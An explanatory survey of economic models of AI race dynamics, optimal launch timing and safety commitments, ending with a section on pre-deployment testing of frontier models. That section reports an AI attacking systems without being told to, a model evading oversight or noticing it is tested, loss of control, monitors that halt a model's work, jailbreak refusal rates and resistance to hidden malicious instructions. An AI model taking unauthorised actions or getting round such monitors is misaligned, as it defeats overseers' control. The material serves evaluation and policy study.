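In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning by waiting and learning by use together. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot later scale it back. The firm is more eager to scale up than society is, either because it takes an unusually large share of the gains or because it does not bear all the harm. A regulator can use taxes, caps or both, but does not know exactly what the firm has learned or how eager it is.

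Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case outcome than an adaptive speed limit, when the worst case covers anything the firm might have learned and however eager it might be to scale. The limit caps how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap by using the latest evidence to work out how far it would go if it controlled the technology itself. The firm pays no tax and may scale as slowly as it likes below the cap.

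The basic idea of the proof is that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener than society to go ahead. If even this firm stays below the cap, it has learned something worrying or has good reason to wait for more information, and society benefits from its caution. If the firm wants to go faster, the cap stops it.

A regulator might announce one policy and later have reason to replace it. A firm that expects this may change its behaviour to influence the new policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, of the policies that offer the same guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem.

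The theorem covers the form of the limit. To set its level, the regulator still has to judge how dangerous the technology is, and with poor information could set it much too high or too low. The model also assumes a single firm that cannot hide how far it has scaled. Real regulators would find it hard to check how far a company has scaled, especially when it uses an AI system only internally.

### How long to wait for safety research

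Waiting can also make a technology safer, if researchers use the time to find better protections. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how long to wait before launching AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone alive now will eventually die without such AI.

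The average person can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that to 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching now would increase life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the assumed gain in life expectancy. If people would live for 60 more years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%.

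In practice, people can launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that this research reduces the risk p at a rate r per year. Waiting another year then lowers the risk by about r × p. But in that year a fraction m₀ of the population dies of ordinary causes, and each of those people would have had a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The best time to launch is when these balance:

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

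Here m₀ is today's death rate, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The small m₁ term accounts for the ordinary year of life people still enjoy while they wait. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks and rates of progress.

| Chance of killing everyone if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
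| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough to make the AI safer. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, so the calculation favours launching immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

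In Bostrom's calculations, caring less about the distant future makes the best delay longer, because most of those 1,400 years are far away. Expecting a much better quality of life after the launch makes it shorter. Bostrom also suggests that safety research will speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. In many of the examples with this speed-up, the best plan ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it.

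Choosing a launch date based on test results can work better than fixing one in advance. In one version of the calculation, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and its chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. These tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four out of five on average.

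### Danger per month and danger per step

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger from AI. State hazard is the danger of having an AI in use, and it grows with time because each month gives the AI another chance to do harm. Step hazard is the danger of building a more capable system, since nobody knows how it will behave. It depends on how far the developer advances rather than how long that takes.

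Slowing down does not by itself reduce state hazard or step hazard. Suppose that state hazard is 0.01 a month and that an advance in capability adds 0.10 of step hazard. If the advance takes ten months, the hazards add up to 0.20, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.20)). If it takes twenty months, they add up to 0.30 and the chance rises to 26%. The slower path is safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger. If they halve both hazards throughout the twenty months, the total is 0.15 and the chance is 14%.

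Gan's model depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for each new level of capability. Gan works out when the regulator can keep both promises.

The example uses judgements from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, getting from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way is 75%. The ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is 0.0492 a month, and every milestone must arrive within 12 months of its full-speed date.

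Without any protection, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If a developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for building the model. Below that level, no policy can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

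Gan then describes a policy that can keep them. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the original 18-month development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the developer can use the rest for more safety research. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether some other policy would work.

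At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. Customers would get no service for the first 30 months. Over five years, they lose only 13% of the value they would have received from the developer's services, because those services grow so much in the later years. The model leaves out the outside funding that a real company would need to go that long without customers.

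The developer loses less value if safety research is more productive. At the productivity Gan assumes, the developer can keep both promises with 7.5 months of initial safety research and lose 4.1% of five-year value. The remaining risk is again 8%.

A developer can stay within the ceiling and still have a high total risk. If it stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months, it would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's policy has a much lower total risk because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

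### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom favours a pause once the dangerous system exists, but in Gan's main example a one-year pause works best at the very beginning, when it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The two analyses make different assumptions about research on weaker systems. Gan's main example assumes that anything researchers learn early protects every later AI model equally well, and that safety research does not become more productive as AI models improve.

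Gan also tries assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer helps by the end, the best time to pause is month 9.2 of 18. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Pausing too early is therefore safer in this example than pausing too late, since even in the main example a year's pause that begins in the last few weeks does more harm than good. By that point the current model is already dangerous, and little development is left for a pause to make safer.

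Slowing down can make catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts the share of computing power used to develop stronger models from 50% to 7.7%, which delays the final model by a year. In that case, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous model.

### The numbers behind the answers

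None of these models uses a measured probability of catastrophe. Gan's 75% comes from one group's worked example, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. Gan reports that lower figures do not change how productive safety research must be, but this is because the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month and the full-speed risk were 5%, the final model would need only about one halving instead of 5.8. A regulator who chooses a ceiling in advance therefore needs to know how large the danger is.

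Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's earlier model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite wealth and a risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. This doubles the total amount of life, so someone who cares only about that total would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

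Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would take up only 0.001% of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify it. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, but the new calculation leaves future people out.

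That omission has drawn strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would use its narrow calculation to support a vague feeling that faster is better. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one part of a fuller moral view, not the view he would endorse overall.

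The best speed differs even among people alive today. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, while young and comfortable people can wait longer. Jones's formula gives a similar result for income. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a danger of up to 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8%.

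This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains go to the owners and users of AI in rich countries, a poor person elsewhere faces the same danger of extinction for little or no benefit, and so has much less reason to want AI sooner.

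## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

In economic models, a planner weighs all of the danger against all of the benefit. A company that moves faster bears only part of the danger it adds. The rest is an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on other people. Some of what the company gains by finishing first also comes at its rivals' expense.

Suppose three labs are equally advanced, and each could finish a model a month sooner by cutting its safety work short. The extra month is worth $3 billion to a lab, all of it business taken from the other two. But each lab that hurries also adds a risk of disaster that costs every lab $1 billion on average. Whatever the others do, a lab gains $3 billion by hurrying and loses $1 billion, so all three hurry. Then no lab is ahead, and each faces $3 billion in expected losses. People outside the industry face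 losses too.

### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds a very powerful AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking in determining who wins.

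A team scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins. The gain and the cost balance when

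s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is above 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader is less safe when its lead is smaller. Its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 4.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
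|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge usually makes this race more dangerous because a leader that knows a rival is close neglects safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the risk from 23% to 12%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take chances with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

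### Why a firm may race to a prize it does not want

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

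The model also has a critical market size above which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose rather than gain, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to every firm. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but a firm that drops out and leaves the race to a rival can expect −8. So every firm is better off trying to build AGI, even though it would rather that nobody did. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want a law that also binds their competitors.

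Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers spend some of them on precautions. A government that restricts computing power could therefore make such a market less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can benefit from convincingly committing to slow down, because its competitors should then slow down too.

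### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of competition by replacing the single developer in the earlier work on risk ceilings with three rival labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research on stronger models, uses 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses. If they survive, one lab wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

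A lab gains about 2.75% of its expected payoff by finishing a month earlier, with 0.25% coming from getting the money sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The three labs share the loss from any added hazard equally, so each bears only a third of the loss its own speed causes. Each lab therefore keeps speeding up until the loss to all three is 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for each month saved.

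A common rule would set the same research share for every lab to maximise their total payoff. One of the labs wins the prize however fast they move, so a month saved is worth only 0.25% to the group, while the total payoff includes the whole loss. Racing labs therefore accept 33 times as much added hazard per month saved as the common rule would allow.

| | Computing power spent on stronger models | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
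|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are the same assumptions as in Gan's earlier work, but the 69 months is a result. The rule behind it is close to a pause at first, but computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By month 69 it has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times the amount the racing labs used for this research at the start.

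In this example, a race between two labs takes 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe, while a race among four takes under 15 months and has an 81% chance. Gan's common rule is based only on the labs' own payoffs, so a rule that included everybody else's losses might be even stricter.

No single split between the prize and the externality correctly explains the labs' haste, because the two forces multiply each other and the result depends on which is removed first. If Gan first removes the prize's reward for speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would achieve. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, the prize's share is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. If the full-speed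 risk is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on stronger models even if speed had no effect on who won.

### What audits and open findings would change

The September 2026 accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, a lab therefore has the same reasons to hurry as before. Saving a month still improves its odds of winning, and the other labs still bear two-thirds of the loss.

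Better safety work can speed up the race. Suppose the audits lead every lab to raise its safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%. Moving a month faster then adds less risk, so the labs move all their remaining computing power, 75% of the total, into stronger models. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while a common rule with the same safety effort would bring it to 4%. If audits instead make safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

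A fall of 21 percentage points is still a large benefit, so this supports using a speed limit alongside audits, not doing without audits. Gan also represents an audit only as more or better safety research. The model does not cover an auditor with the power to halt a training run, who would in effect impose a speed limit.

If every lab immediately publishes what it learns about building stronger models, all three advance together. No lab can get ahead, so working faster no longer helps it win the prize. One lab's extra research brings everyone's finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much hazard. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, the lab slows to the pace the common rule would set.

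Real companies could avoid this outcome in many ways. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and one that holds back its best results again has a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could read the findings too. Gan's calculation considers only catastrophes in which a model escapes control, so it also leaves out criminals who might use published methods.

Gan also tests what happens when one lab slows down alone. If it cuts its research on stronger models to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. So the rivals also slow down in this example, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest, but they make up only a small part of the difference. With a smaller prize, they could speed up instead.

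### When competitors can answer each other

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends on each lab choosing one research share for the whole period. Real companies can watch their rivals and adjust if one breaks the pledge.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If either firm exceeds that level, both face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances.

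If both firms race instead of staying at the safe level, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard from racing is smaller than this, the two firms together are better off racing, and no agreement to stay at the safe level can last. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is greater than that, the leading firm gains by slowing for a time even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both cannot last. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are hazards of 0.5 and 1.

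Between those limits, either racing or restraint can persist. Both firms prefer restraint, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The firms can keep to the safe level if each believes that cheating would start a race. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so at low hazards both firms may be content to race even though the race is terrible for everyone else.

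Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can build a stronger model internally and its rival learns of the model only when it is deployed, the firm can gain a large lead before the rival reacts. When the hazard is moderate, restraint therefore lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. This is a strong reason for developers to disclose what their internal models can do.

Disclosure is safer when it comes with an agreement than when it simply shows each company how close the others are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals raises the danger because teams choose a safety level once and have no agreement to protect, so they can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In a continuing relationship, the same information lets firms catch a rival that breaks an agreement.

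In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and study firms that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each firm would like both to stop, but prefers to stop second. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster.

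Firms in this model may also suspect that a rival would not stop under any circumstances. If they trust each other too little, they always race. With a moderate amount of trust, they may stop immediately or never. With a lot of trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped loses less by waiting to find out.

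### Promises with penalties

A company can build trust by making a promise it would suffer for breaking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such promises in a race between two teams. A team that works safely spends money and advances one step at a time. A team that works unsafely avoids that expense and advances 1.5 steps, but if it wins after ignoring safety throughout, it has a probability p of a setback that destroys its gains.

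If both teams ignore safety, they finish 1.5 times as fast but lose the prize with probability p. They do better than two safe teams if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below 33%. When p is between 33% and 78%, both teams would do better if both were safe, but unsafe work still tends to spread because an unsafe team beats a safe rival. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that safe work prevails without any rules.

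Before racing, each team can offer to sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if the other team also signs. If a team breaks the agreement, either the other team or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down, though a team that punishes its rival also slows itself down. Han and colleagues let five strategies compete, and teams tend to copy those that do well.

| Strategy | Offers to sign? | Behaviour |
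|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other team signs, unsafe if it refuses; punishes breaches |
| Safe signer | Yes | Same as the enforcer, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | Always safe |

Open risk-takers dominate at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the middle range, and safe non-signers at higher risks. These results are close to the best for the two teams at each level of risk. Results are worse without an agreement, when teams punish all unsafe work. If punishment is effective and does little harm to the team imposing it, it suppresses unsafe work even at low risk, where both teams would gain from working unsafely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* also describes this problem. Weak punishment leaves a lot of unsafe work in the middle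 range.

Voluntary agreements therefore work better than having no rules when risk is in the middle range. They work better than punishing everyone when risk is low, and also in much of the middle range if punishment is weak. An all-knowing regulator could do just as well by punishing unsafe work only where it is harmful, but Han and colleagues point out that nobody knows the risk of a new technology early on.

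The agreements work largely because enforcers do not let anyone exploit them. Enforcers act safely only if their rival also signs, so a team that refuses to sign has to race an unsafe rival and cannot overtake a careful one. Most promises by AI companies have neither this condition nor a penalty for breaking them, so the model gives little reason to expect them to work. Even with a penalty, some teams cheat when punishing them does too much harm to the punisher.

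The model's low-risk range also depends on Han and colleagues' assumption that a setback harms only the team that took the risk. A 30% chance that a company loses its own prize might be acceptable, but a 30% chance of an epidemic would not be. Once outsiders can be hurt, safe work becomes better for society at much lower risks.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covers 338 people.

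The experiment supported neither of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. If an opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of doing the same nearly doubled in the main statistical models.

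The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, and one who was behind was more likely to. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

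The players also endangered only themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a shared danger. They couldn't make promises either, though Han and colleagues mention older experiments, in games not about AI, in which commitments helped people cooperate. Still, the copying suggests that one careless competitor could make others careless, and that visible restraint might spread in the same way.

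### A rival abroad

Many people argue that even if American companies could agree to slow down, China would overtake them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who fears that a country a few months behind could be "permanently left behind". It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but a superintelligence could win as soon as someone switches it on, leaving the other side no chance to retaliate.

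This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. The alternative is to treat it as a trust game, often called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and builds only because it fears the other will.

The size of the danger determines which game the countries are playing. Suppose that winning is worth W, that a catastrophe costs D, and that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability q. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

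q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a game of trust once q passes 10%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. A government that cares enormously about winning, or that thinks loss of control is very unlikely, is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, but it affects how much the countries need to trust each other. If D = 9W, q = 20%, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that the other side will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% confident. If losing is only as bad as winning is good but q is 12%, just above the crossover, it needs to be 81% confident. So an agreement is still possible despite Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind, but that fear means each side needs much better evidence that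 the other is complying.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Superintelligence would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever ran it could gain more power than a democracy can restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational governments are in a trust game and should focus on checking that nobody is building superintelligence.

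They expect such checks to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI, but that is now doubtful because the companies with the strongest models use the same chips and staff to serve customers and to automate their own research. An inspector might therefore struggle to tell a permitted project from a forbidden one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may apply to the United States and China. If so, hidden internal progress would damage a treaty as much as it would damage an agreement between companies.

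An American pledge can still be useful without a treaty if American companies are far enough ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a fully informed leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest competitor. Suppose that e is 1, that several American labs are within 0.1 of each other in capability, and that the best foreign lab is 0.4 behind the leader. If all the labs compete, the leader's safety is 0.1. If the American labs bind themselves not to overtake each other, the foreign lab becomes the nearest competitor and the leader's safety can rise to 0.4. If the foreign lab is also only 0.1 behind, the leader's safety stays at 0.1 even with the pledge.

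American companies' lead over foreign rivals also limits how much time a pledge can add. Gan leaves these rivals out, but the table of racing and coordinated labs gives a rough idea of the effect. With a year's lead, the companies could cut the risk from 75% to 47% by using all of it. The full common rule adds 51 months, which would require a far longer lead or the rivals' cooperation. Lifland bases the case for an international agreement on a similar comparison.

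In a prisoner's dilemma, a foreign rival keeps building no matter what American companies promise, so they should use up their lead only where the extra time makes their models safer. In a trust game, they can achieve more by promising to slow down further if the rival also slows down and lets them check, a conditional promise like that of the enforcers in the model by Han and colleagues. The United States could make that offer credibly only if it could hold its own companies to it.

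## Testing before release and releasing in stages

Companies can agree to hold back dangerous models only if they can tell which ones are dangerous. They find out mainly through pre-deployment evaluation, testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone puts it to use. OpenAI's account of how it evaluated GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is a useful guide to the process.

### From a list of dangers to a decision

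A developer first chooses which dangers to test for. Most test whether a model can help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, whether it can hack, and whether it can work for long periods without supervision. Testers then need tasks that stand in for each danger. Anthropic lists such tasks in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety. They include long virology problems and a test of whether the model can evade the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. The card also lists an uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with or without the model so that testers can measure how much it helps.

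Next, the testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it refuses, lacks the right tool or was given a badly worded request, and an attacker could later fix all of these problems. OpenAI therefore measured Astra's hacking ability without the restrictions on ordinary users, using the fuller access that it gives people who defend computer systems. Testers also have to allow for repeated attempts. A model that breaks into a system in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

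High scores can also mislead if a model has seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it attacked a well-protected browser and could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file.

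The testers compare these results with a capability threshold that the company has promised to act on under its safety framework. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A test score alone can't determine whether a model meets this definition, because somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI weighed the scores and the experts' findings and decided that Astra had reached the threshold.

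A developer can also compare a new model with one that it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low risk from misalignment. Such comparisons save time, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. A month later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain.

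When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI had to protect against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without being told to. To stop misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts that looked risky. To stop unauthorised actions, it set up automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and can halt its work. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

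The testers then attack the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written as jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. For a related set of tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the jailbreaks came from an attacking program that had supplied none of Astra's training examples. This precaution is sensible because a model can learn to refuse familiar attacks and still comply with new ones.

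Even a low failure rate can be serious when attackers keep trying. In another test, OpenAI hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read, and Astra resisted them 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If every attempt were independent, Astra would withstand 100 attacks in a row 81% of the time, compared with 2% at the old rate. But it would withstand 1,000 in a row only 12% of the time.

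Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen the protections. Later that month it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay is some evidence that the company's tests can stop a launch, although OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under unusual pressure to look careful.

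After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring new models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before internal use. It also restricted who could use them at first, and paused work that did not meet the new rules.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff have the most time to test a model and the deepest access to it. They can test unfinished versions, turn off the safeguards and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But they have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to release the model.

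How much outside evaluators can learn depends on the access and time the company gives them. An evaluator who can use only the finished product may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it. An evaluator with an unrestricted version can find out what the model would do if someone removed the filter, and one who can read the chain of thought can check whether the model identified the task as a test. Evaluators also need time to learn how to get good results from an unfamiliar model, because until then the model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

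The main US government testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with frontier developers to test their models before release. Government testers may know classified details about weapons and hacking that a company's staff do not. Anthropic's list of biological tests includes an exercise with CAISI in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model.

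Private evaluators also test models. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its findings were consistent with the company's view that the models were speeding up AI research no faster than existing trends would suggest. Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test whether hidden instructions could hijack Astra. Private evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the developer usually has a large say in how much time and access they get.

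### The White House tests of hacking ability

The newest government tests cover only hacking. Officials began considering such tests after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump was due to sign an order in May that would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, but he cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of the American lead over China.

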